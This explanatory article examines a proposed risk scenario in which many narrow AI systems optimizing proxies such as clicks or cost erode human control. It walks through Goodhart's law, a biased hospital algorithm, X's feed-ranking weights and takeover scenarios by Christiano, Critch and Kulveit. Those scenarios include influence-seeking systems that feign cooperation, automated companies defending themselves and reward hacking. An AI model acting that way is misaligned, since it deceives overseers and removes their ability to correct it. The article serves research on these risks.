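# Loss of control through many narrow AI systems that optimize proxies

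## What is a narrow proxy optimizer, and why might many of them be dangerous?

Loss of control through narrow AI systems is a proposed scenario in which many specialized systems together could leave people unable to steer their society, even though no single system tries to take control. Each system is tuned to raise one number, such as minutes watched, quarterly profit or the fall in reported crime. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve one very capable system with its own aims. Loss of control here means people's lasting inability to correct or redirect the systems that shape their society. A biased decision or a harmful product does not count as long as somebody can still find and fix the fault. The central example is the recommender system, the software that selects and orders posts, videos or products for each user.

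### Proxies, optimizers and agents

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Schools, for example, use test scores as a proxy for how much pupils learn. A proxy optimizer is any system trained, tuned or selected to raise a proxy.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) counts as optimization any feedback that promotes the increase of the proxy, whether through incentives, reinforcement or selection. By that standard, a company that tries two ranking formulas and keeps the one that gets more clicks is optimizing clicks, even if each formula is a fixed list of weights. The optimization can happen during training or within the company, so the resulting software need not pursue a goal or search for the best answer while it runs.

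A narrow system works in only one domain, however well it performs there. An agent chooses actions based on how it expects them to affect a goal, usually over several steps. A general agent can pursue goals across most domains, including new ones.

Breadth, capability and agency vary separately, so a narrow AI system can still be highly capable or act as an agent. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. It was superhuman at chess, and within the game it was an agent, because it chose each move for its effect many moves later. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, does its one task more accurately than the most capable scientists, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but it only outputs predictions and takes no actions. A crude credit-scoring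 formula is narrow, mediocre and passive. A chatbot that can answer a question on any subject is broad, but it isn't pursuing a plan when it answers a single question.

Some researchers have turned these distinctions into scales. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes a framework that grades a system, task by task, by the share of people it outperforms: "competent" above 50%, "expert" above 90%, "virtuoso" above 99%, and "superhuman" when it beats everyone. The Go program AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats generality as a matter of degree, with agents ranging from highly specialized ones to general-purpose ones that move between domains. So a narrow system can be weak or strong, it may or may not plan, and its one domain can be as important as choosing what a billion people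 read.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy is useful because it moves with the goal, but it may stop doing so when someone optimizes for it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) notes that the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's generalization.

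The slogan form of Goodhart's law doesn't explain the mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the paper, G is the true goal and M is the metric. A hypothetical regulator cannot see G, so it keeps only the options whose M is above some threshold.

The simplest reason for M and G to differ is noise. Suppose M equals G plus a random error. Choosing the options with the highest M favors lucky errors as well as high G, so the chosen options' G is on average lower than their M. If G and the error both follow a normal distribution around zero with equal variance, the expected value of G is half of M, so an option that scores 4 on the proxy is worth 2 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and hold that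 it affects every inexact metric. It is fairly benign in this simple model, because selecting harder on M still increases G, though by less than M increases, and a statistician who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee. The proxy tracks the goal over its ordinary range but not at extreme values, and selection pushes toward those extremes. For example, readings from wind gauges that read too low beyond their design limit are a good guide to damage in ordinary storms but not in severe ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this failure in AI training. Early in training, a high score from an automated evaluator goes with real quality. Strong optimization then moves the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

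Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship between the metric and the goal. For example, a teacher who raises everyone's grades changes the metric without changing how much students have learned.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when a second party has different aims. In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, who feared plague, offered one cent for every rat tail. John and colleagues recount that tailless rats were soon running about the city and that some residents had begun to breed rats for the bounty. When the program ended, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

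Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to game the measure. John and colleagues emphasize that machine learning research has shown that proxies fail as a result of being optimized, even without intentional gaming. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise attributes the gap to the proxy rather than to the optimizer's intent. This matters a good deal for narrow systems because most of them have virtually no intentions.

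Not every proxy is harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a catalog of possible failures, cautions that a positive correlation does not guarantee that maximizing the proxy maximizes the target, but also that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. When they are relatively common, the options with the top scores tend to be the ones with the biggest errors. They also distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing is merely useless for the goal, from a strong form in which it does harm.

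The danger from a proxy optimizer also depends on how capable it is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward will bring about catastrophe, unless the designers specify the reward in astronomical detail. It also proves what it names Goldilocks' law, which says that if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, some proxy leads to better results than the status quo. Narrowness looks like one such constraint. But both theorems concern one agent with one reward, so they don't address the worry about what thousands of narrow systems do together.

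### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

Many American health systems run care-management programs that give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and more appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose candidates. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply this kind of software to about 200 million people a year.

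Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, objective and scores of a widely used healthcare product, along with patients' later outcomes. Outsiders seldom see this information. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year. The hospital used that prediction as its measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for a care program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who decided whether to enroll them.

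The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic conditions compared with 3.8 for White patients.

This happened because, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. Obermeyer and colleagues say the likely reasons are poverty and other barriers to getting care, and distrust or discrimination in the doctor's office. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to other patients. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, this metric has an ignored additional cause, because cost depends on access to care as well as need.

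To estimate how much care this misdirected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction in which sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier White patients above it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, though the higher figure is a benchmark and not the result of a working algorithm. They also trained new models on the hospital's data that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other's outcome reasonably well, so an ordinary accuracy check would have given little reason to prefer one to the other.

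Doctors made the final decision for many patients but corrected little. The enrolled group was 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made it 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing the target with an index that combined health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the manufacturer planned to include the improvement in a future version.

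This software had no plan and no general ability. It produced a score, which hospitals routinely used to allocate nurses' time. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how accurately they predicted cost, so a hospital that switched vendors could easily have bought another product that also used cost as a proxy for need. The case only partly illustrates Goodhart's law, because the gap between cost and need existed before anyone trained a model on it, and the study did not measure whether relying on the score widened that gap.

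### The argument in five steps

The argument that many such systems could add up to a loss of control goes back to *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) restated it as a sequence of steps. Without the final step, the argument would describe a world full of systems with badly chosen goals that people could still change, as the hospital software's maker set about doing.

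1. **Proxies are easier to optimize than goals.** In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants offers no quick score to learn from. The section "What does a recommender system optimize, and what happens to what it leaves out?" tests this step on systems in use.

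2. **Machine learning widens the gap.** It can search through far more strategies than people could try by hand, and it needs a written objective to search with. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from a policy research center at Georgetown University, observes that much of the field's progress came on tasks where good-enough proxies were easy to find. "Can a recommender system learn to change its users without planning to?" examines how far such a search can go when the users' own wants are among the things it can alter.

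3. **Institutions that use such systems gain ground.** Clarke's example is a police department with a crime-rate target and a tight budget. It does better on the target with a cheap predictive algorithm than with extra staff to think about fairness, and a chief who gives the algorithm up risks worse figures and a stalled career. "Do many narrow optimizers push society in one direction or cancel out?" takes up this competitive pressure.

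4. **Proxies and goals diverge.** As the systems make more of the decisions, they push their numbers past the range in which those numbers tracked anything worth having. Profit then comes from manipulating customers, and reported crime falls because the police suppress complaints. The evidence from deployed systems is in "What have recommender systems been shown to do to users and politics?", while the section on whether optimizers cancel out asks if the separate divergences add up.

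5. **Correction becomes too hard.** For a while people notice the failures, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. Christiano expects that work to outgrow human reasoning and to need automated trial and error of its own, steered by yet another easily measured objective. Clarke adds that influential people who profit from the systems will resist reform and that society may come to depend on them. The end point is lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse even if they want to. "Could narrow systems resist correction without becoming general?" tests whether the systems themselves could stand in the way, and "How well have people regained control of recommender systems so far?" looks at the record of attempts.

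## Where does the scenario come from, and do its authors leave out general agents?

Most of the published argument comes from three texts. Christiano's essay appeared in 2019. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published an essay in 2021 on failures that have no single culprit. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a long 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. These texts are mostly not warnings about narrow AI, though they are easy to read that way because in all three, people lose control without any one AI system having to seize it. Christiano says he took no position on whether the systems are narrow, and the main scenarios in the other two depend on software that can do most of what people do.

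### What Christiano's essay describes

Christiano thinks failure will probably not come from one malicious system that quickly overpowers everyone else, and he tells his alternative in two parts.

The five-step argument comes from Part I, "You get what you measure". Christiano illustrates the argument's first step, that proxies are easier to optimize than goals, with five comparisons. It is easier to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, easier to reduce their feeling of uncertainty than to increase their knowledge, and easier to raise their reported life satisfaction than to help them live well. It is also easier to lower reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to make someone richer on paper than to give them more real control over resources.

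Christiano then describes how four proxies eventually fail. Corporations pursuing profit end up manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors in these increasingly profitable companies try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces create a false sense of security and hide their own failures. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually the easiest way to keep up that appearance is to weaken the public's ability to see the problems.

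The scenario has no clear moment of failure. Some states may try to stop the process, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because for a while almost everyone really is getting richer and the loss of control looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The scenario is also difficult to test, because a society in its early stages would be hard to tell from one that merely has bad metrics and strong lobbyists.

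Part II is about systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of possible policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would also score well, because systems become trusted and widely used by performing well. Developers who favor systems that seem cooperative may only teach influence-seekers to seem cooperative. The scenario can end suddenly, when many automated systems fail together during a war or a serious cyberattack and the influence-seeking ones that remain are too sophisticated to remove. It can also end quietly, when military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

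Christiano later said the difference is that people get what they measure in Part I but not in Part II. A system that raises clicks because its owner scores it on clicks therefore belongs in Part I.

Christiano's replies to readers made Part I sound less gentle. One reader complained that the essay hid the fact that AI systems end up controlling military force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, and said the period in Part I could seem brief to an onlooker. He had focused on that period because he thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome. A reader also doubted that a half-lost world could last, arguing that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation for clicks, while people who could no longer undo such things would go on to lose nearly everything.

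### Did he mean narrow AI?

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote about dangers that do not depend on autonomous agents with general abilities, and he included Part I among them. He took it to be about competitive pressure to use narrow, non-agentic AI trained on easily measured metrics. Christiano answered that he had meant no such distinction and did not think he had said anything about narrowness or agency. In his view, whether a system optimizes something measurable has little to do with how broad or agentic it is. Ngo then added a note that this did not seem to be the intended interpretation and that he no longer fully endorsed the section. (He also doubted that narrow systems could do what the story requires, an objection that "Could narrow systems resist correction without becoming general?" examines.)

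When Ngo asked, Christiano confirmed that the systems in Part I, like those in Part II, understand the world in detail and adapt their behavior to reach specific goals. Part I is easy to misread because Christiano writes that human reasoning will lose ground to reasoning "honed by trial-and-error", which suggests simple programs that try things until a number goes up. He meant that developers work by trial and error. They can't see what a system is doing internally, so they choose among systems by results, and the one they choose may understand its task very well. Christiano also thought it plausible that systems trained on short tasks would learn to plan over much longer periods. A model that has learned to combine plans for hours into plans for days, and those into plans for weeks, might go on to plan for months and years in the same way.

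In the same exchange, Ngo offered Facebook's news feed as an example of something that steers the future weakly, toward political polarization, without being an agent. Christiano thought it steered toward polarization only in the sense that a toaster steers the world toward more toast. If polarization is a side effect of showing people what they click on, a better feed will not necessarily polarize them more. He thought A/B testing, in which a company tries two versions on random groups of users and keeps the one that scores better, was much closer to real steering. Such tests, if extended to more users and longer periods, would push the future toward whatever the company was scoring. On this view, the company's repeated choice among versions is a possible source of danger in a recommender system, as well as the ranking software.

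In 2020, Clarke restated Christiano's argument, using a cheap crime-prediction algorithm as an example. A year later, Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven takeover scenarios, including both parts of Christiano's essay and two of Critch's stories. They stated that all seven involve highly agentic and generally capable AI, and they named Part I explicitly. Even a careful reader could therefore confuse narrow systems with general agents.

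Clarke and Martin added that people had hardly discussed takeover by narrow agents, and said they would welcome more work on it. They thought takeover by non-agentic systems seemed implausible, because such systems are by definition worse than people at making plans. That judgment depends on their definition of takeover, which "Is this AI takeover or a different kind of risk?" compares with others. They left open whether non-agentic AI could cause an existential catastrophe in some other way.

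The distinction affects how to read one of the few estimates on the subject. Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked leading AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely different scenarios were to have been the cause. On average, the respondents gave Part I 18%, slightly more than the 16% each for Part II and for a single superintelligence. Because the 18% is for Christiano's story, it doesn't show how likely the same researchers would find a version with only narrow systems.

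### Critch's processes without a culprit

Competition is part of the explanation in Christiano's essay, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) makes it central. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

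His main example is the Production Web, which he tells in several versions. The first goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions.
2. Managers discover that the software can run their teams directly and even settle some conflicts. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
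3. Highly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin trading with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until together they can operate without outside input. One of them builds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, with generous retirement packages.
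4. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Meanwhile people receive plenty of very cheap goods. Antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, so it is hard to bring a case.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

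In another version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate too, and countries with loose rules grow so fast that stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce faster keeps removing whatever is slow, including people. Fixing or shutting down one company would therefore change little.

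Critch offers two explanations of the disaster and regards them as compatible. In the first, many agents each played a significant part and none was mainly responsible. In the second, competitive pressure gradually excluded people from control. Someone who accepts the first would try to give every AI system a strong preference against marginalizing people, while someone who accepts the second would try to make competition less intense. Critch thinks both measures are probably necessary.

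The story has many agents, although no single one is to blame. The companies' software plans, negotiates, manages people and does engineering. "Agent-agnostic" means that it doesn't matter which agents carry out the steps.

The same essay does contain one story that could happen with only narrow systems. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Critch also gives a version in which officials decide to retaliate because of a false alarm. An attack detector doesn't need to plan or have general ability. But a single error causes the disaster, so the story doesn't support the idea of a slow drift toward bad proxies.

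Readers of Critch's essay disagreed about how much it had shown. One thought it was among the most important essays on the subject because it showed that the danger doesn't have to come from an agent trying to take over the world. The same reader was not convinced that companies would always adopt the most efficient option, since big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can push back. Another replied that most of the problem is about agency and that the essay was a distraction from it.

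### What happens when institutions stop needing people

The Production Web leaves people dependent on companies that no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues build their whole argument on institutions ceasing to need people. They hold that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, both because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human work and thought. Institutions that neglect people too badly therefore tend to weaken themselves. People rarely notice this second protection because every society so far has had it.

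In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labor for more than a century. People can buy things largely because they earn wages. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what they want. The state also depends on people, both for taxes and as soldiers and police, who could refuse an order. In countries that live off oil revenue, for example, the government depends less on taxpayers and can ignore them more freely.

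Culture is the least obvious case. Ideas have spread through people, so an idea that ruined the communities holding it usually disappeared with them. AI that creates and passes on ideas by itself would remove that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government may not be able to correct a bad economy, because the economy also influences the government. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If the state instead taxes AI and hands out the money, citizens come to rely on the state just as it stops relying on them. At the mild end, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have little say. At the extreme, they can't afford food or energy even though the economy is booming.

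AI systems don't have to seek power for this to happen. The paper says the process could run without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", as people and institutions follow their own local incentives. Every system could be following its instructions. The paper also covers proxy optimizers. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes systems "advancing proxies of success" that don't quite match what is good for people.

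Kulveit and colleagues assume AI with broad abilities. They contrast it with earlier machines that automated narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. When those machines arrived, workers could move on to something else, so institutions still needed them. The paper's AI, by contrast, could compete with people across nearly all mental work. David Duvenaud, a co-author, discussed the thesis with Robert Wiblin, whose summary also starts from AI that can do all the work a human can do. Thousands of narrow systems might together cover most jobs, but that would need a separate argument.

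### Criticisms and follow-ups since 2025

The authors also published the argument as a position paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. Much of the criticism since then has been about who would end up with the power.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts the point about culture, that human societies could only adopt ideas that kept people productive and alive, and that AI could remove that constraint. But he finds the argument for gradual disempowerment convincing only where it relies on misaligned AI or ends with power in the hands of a few people. He argues that if AI systems do what people want, owners of capital can have AI invest for them, and officials can correct a government's AI before it sidelines them.

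Kulveit replied that a government's AI would serve the institution, not the person nominally in charge. His example was Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although the king has little say over it. Another reader pointed out that English kings lost their powers after one was beheaded and another was overthrown, which sounds more like a violent takeover than a quiet drift.

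Another critic asked for a simple story in which each step is plausible and AI ends up with the power. The critic thought power could just as easily go to shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, and asked, for example, how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. One of the paper's authors agreed that the link with takeover needed more explanation, and said gradual disempowerment was interesting partly because it could make takeover more likely. Critch's Production Web is perhaps the closest to the story the critic wanted, and it relies on very capable software at almost every step.

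In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse and describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect AI to do, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. They may therefore organize, fight or reverse course well before AI reaches its full power.

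This is a serious gap in any prediction that disempowerment is the likely outcome. It weakens the claim that disempowerment is possible less. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, regulation and democratic reform, although they expect competition to erode such efforts. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the scenario is. One reason it gives for worrying less is that advanced AI might help people solve the problem.

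Other researchers have built on the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. In its worked example, AI displaces workers, who can then no longer pay for basic needs. Subramanyam Sahoo, in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), places the main mechanism in government. Once AI allocates resources according to what attracts attention, institutions come to see careful human deliberation as a slow and expensive obstacle, and they cut it. As the title indicates, Sahoo assumes that general AI already exists.

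*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at the problem on the scale of individual chatbot users. On this account, relying on a chatbot is disempowering only when it distorts what people believe about reality or leads them to value judgments that are not authentically their own. This connects to the larger scenario if teams of people and AI with these distortions still outcompete people working alone, because important work could then drift from human values. The paper is closer to present-day evidence than the others, but it too offers little evidence about narrow systems, because chatbots are broad ones.

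### The narrow version is a separate hypothesis

The strictly narrow version therefore has little support in this literature. Ngo stated it most clearly, but he doubted it and then withdrew it as a reading of Christiano. Its defenders can still draw on much of this work. Christiano explains why measurable goals win out, Critch shows how competition can produce an outcome that no company chose, and Kulveit and colleagues show how obedient systems could together produce a bad result.

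Someone defending a version with only narrow systems can't use either scenario's explanation of why people would be unable to stop it. In the Production Web, the companies can defend themselves, and in *Gradual Disempowerment*, institutions no longer need human workers. If every system were narrow, people would probably still do much of the planning and run most institutions, so a defender has to explain why people could not change the targets or switch the systems off.

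| Text or story | How narrow are its systems? | How agentic are they? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part I | The essay doesn't say, but the systems understand the world in detail | Highly, by Christiano's later account: they adapt their behavior to reach goals |
| Christiano, Part II | Broad | Highly: they seek influence |
| Ngo's reading of Part I, since withdrawn | Narrow | Not agentic |
| Critch, Production Web | Broad: management, negotiation and engineering | Highly, though no single agent is to blame |
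| Critch, automatic retaliation | Narrow: attack detection | Barely: they follow a preset rule |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Broad: AI can replace people in almost all roles | Agency is possible but not necessary |

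## What does a recommender system optimize, and what happens to what it leaves out?

A loss-of-control scenario with only narrow systems can at least start with existing software. The software that ranks a social media feed only chooses what each user sees next. It does this by maximizing a score based on engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

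X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of how this works. It is the only major social network that has published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing described the 2023 code as highly redacted and doubted that anyone could learn much from it. On August 13, 2026, X added the weights it uses to rank posts, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Outsiders still can't confirm that the public code is exactly what X runs.

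### From a few thousand posts to 35

When a user opens the main feed, X first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, describes two main sources of these posts. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves posts that look promising for that user, including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

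Phoenix also makes the predictions, estimating about sixty things for each candidate post, such as how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. According to xAI's *X Algorithm* (2026), the company adapted this model from Grok-1, its general-purpose language model, to do one narrow task.

The next step combines the predictions into one number:

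score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

The weights are positive for actions X wants and negative for those it doesn't. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular user will take the action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Reports are very rare, so the predicted probability of one is tiny, and it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. Many readers of the August code missed that the weights apply to probabilities. They divided the weight of a report (−234) by the weight of a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

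X has changed some of the weights since August. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* lists the new values from the release of early December 2026. Suppose two of a user's friends, each of whom follows the user and is followed back, post about a new local tax. One writes a careful explanation and the other an angry one-liner. The example below scores both posts using X's weights and made-up probabilities.

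| Action by the user | Weight | Explanation: probability | Explanation: points | One-liner: probability | One-liner: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 12% | 0.085 | 6% | 0.042 |
| Click | 0.274 | 20% | 0.055 | 5% | 0.014 |
| Reply to a mutual follow | 20 | 1% | 0.200 | 5% | 1.000 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 1% | 0.200 | 0.5% | 0.100 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.2% | −0.111 | 0.6% | −0.334 |
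| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.43** | | **0.70** |

The one-liner wins because the user is much more likely to reply to it, even though they are half as likely to like it and three times as likely to dismiss it. The negative weights can still change the result: if the chance of a "not interested" were 1.2% instead of 0.6%, the one-liner's score would fall to 0.37 and it would lose. But no row in the table records whether a post is true or whether it helped the user understand the tax better. Truth and understanding can affect the score only by changing what the user does.

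Less information is public about other platforms. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, quote a 2021 press report that lists TikTok's signals as "likes, comments and playtime", without giving their weights.

X then adjusts the order. In the August code, a post with more negative than positive points drops below all the others. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. The software multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, along with those of replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. It may move one post by a little-known author up to about fifteenth place. Another step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-duplicates don't fill the feed. X keeps 50 posts, removes any that break its visibility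 rules, shows 35, and may rearrange those so that ads appear next to suitable content.

Several of these rules add something the sum lacks. Phoenix scores each post independently of the others, so the sum can't reward variety, and X's engineers had to write rules to add it.

### People choose the weights, and tests choose the version

Phoenix learns its probabilities from data, but the weights are constants in a configuration file that X's staff can edit. According to Mick, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. Two of those steps are increases of exactly 10% and the last is 5%, which suggests that someone chose the values by hand rather than fitting them to data. Earlier, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted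 that Twitter had already updated its 2023 weights once since publishing them.

Changing one weight can reverse a ranking. The reply weight of 20 in the example applies only to original posts by mutual follows. In the August code, the ordinary reply weight was 5, and staff had added a bonus of 15 for such posts to encourage conversation between people who know each other. Without the bonus, the explanation would score 0.28 and the angry one-liner −0.05, so the explanation would rank first even though the model and its predictions about the user were the same.

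Users also adapt to the weights. Once people know that replies raise a post's ranking, some write posts mainly to draw replies, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. X has responded with labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, "predicted replies are not counted" for such posts. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was already active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

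Companies usually decide whether to keep a change like the bonus for friends by running an A/B test, which here would compare the old and new weights on a metric such as time spent. X's code includes a tool that could serve such experiments. It assigns each pairing of a post and a viewer to one of 100 stable groups, so that engineers can withhold the post in a fixed share of pairings. The default share is zero. The code also contains features that staff have built but not turned on. One would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew unusually many reposts per like, a pattern X labels "negativity". Another predicts whether the user will finish a video, but its weight is currently zero.

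The metric used to judge these tests may matter more than any single weight. Two companies could start from identical code and end up with very different feeds if one kept changes that raised minutes per day and the other kept changes that raised users' satisfaction in a survey a month later. Companies have a reason to prefer minutes because, as Messing points out, people who find the feed engaging stay longer and see more ads. Minutes can also be measured immediately, while a survey costs money and many users ignore it.

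Christiano thought that A/B testing came closer to real steering than the feed itself did, and the division of labor between them supports his view. The ranking software selects posts for the next few minutes, while staff use A/B tests to repeatedly choose the ranking software by the same measure. In practice, then, a recommender system includes the people who propose changes and the metric they use to decide which changes to keep. This process doesn't require the software or the staff to plan where the feed will be in five years.

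### Why optimizing part of what matters can use up the rest

Suppose a platform has ten units of effort to divide between making its posts attractive (a units) and making them informative (b units), and that the value to users is √a + √b. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on either quality adds less value than the one before. The platform raises a because attractiveness affects clicks, while informativeness doesn't affect anything it records.

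The recommender starts with a = 2 for attractiveness and b = 8 for informativeness, which gives users a value of 4.24. Moving effort toward attractiveness raises the value at first, to a maximum of 4.47 at (5, 5). After that, each unit moved takes more value from users than it adds, and the value falls to 4.24 at (8, 2) and 3.16 at (10, 0). Clicks rise the whole way. Because clicks and value rise together at first, somebody who checked the metric against users' real interests early on would have found that it tracked them.

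Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the general case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and would like more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI system) a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

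They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. This doesn't require the robot to be hostile to the omitted attributes, or even to represent them.

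Ending at the floor may be tolerable. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's total utility falls below any given level. First, the floor of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Second, the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as some given level must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, as in the square-root example, are one common way to meet this second condition. When it holds, the result doesn't depend on which attributes the proxy includes or how the robot searches.

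Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community, but they put only ad revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. The feed starts chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. As the system optimizes the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the proxy. These results come from a simulation with an invented utility function, so they show how the mechanism works but don't measure any real feed.

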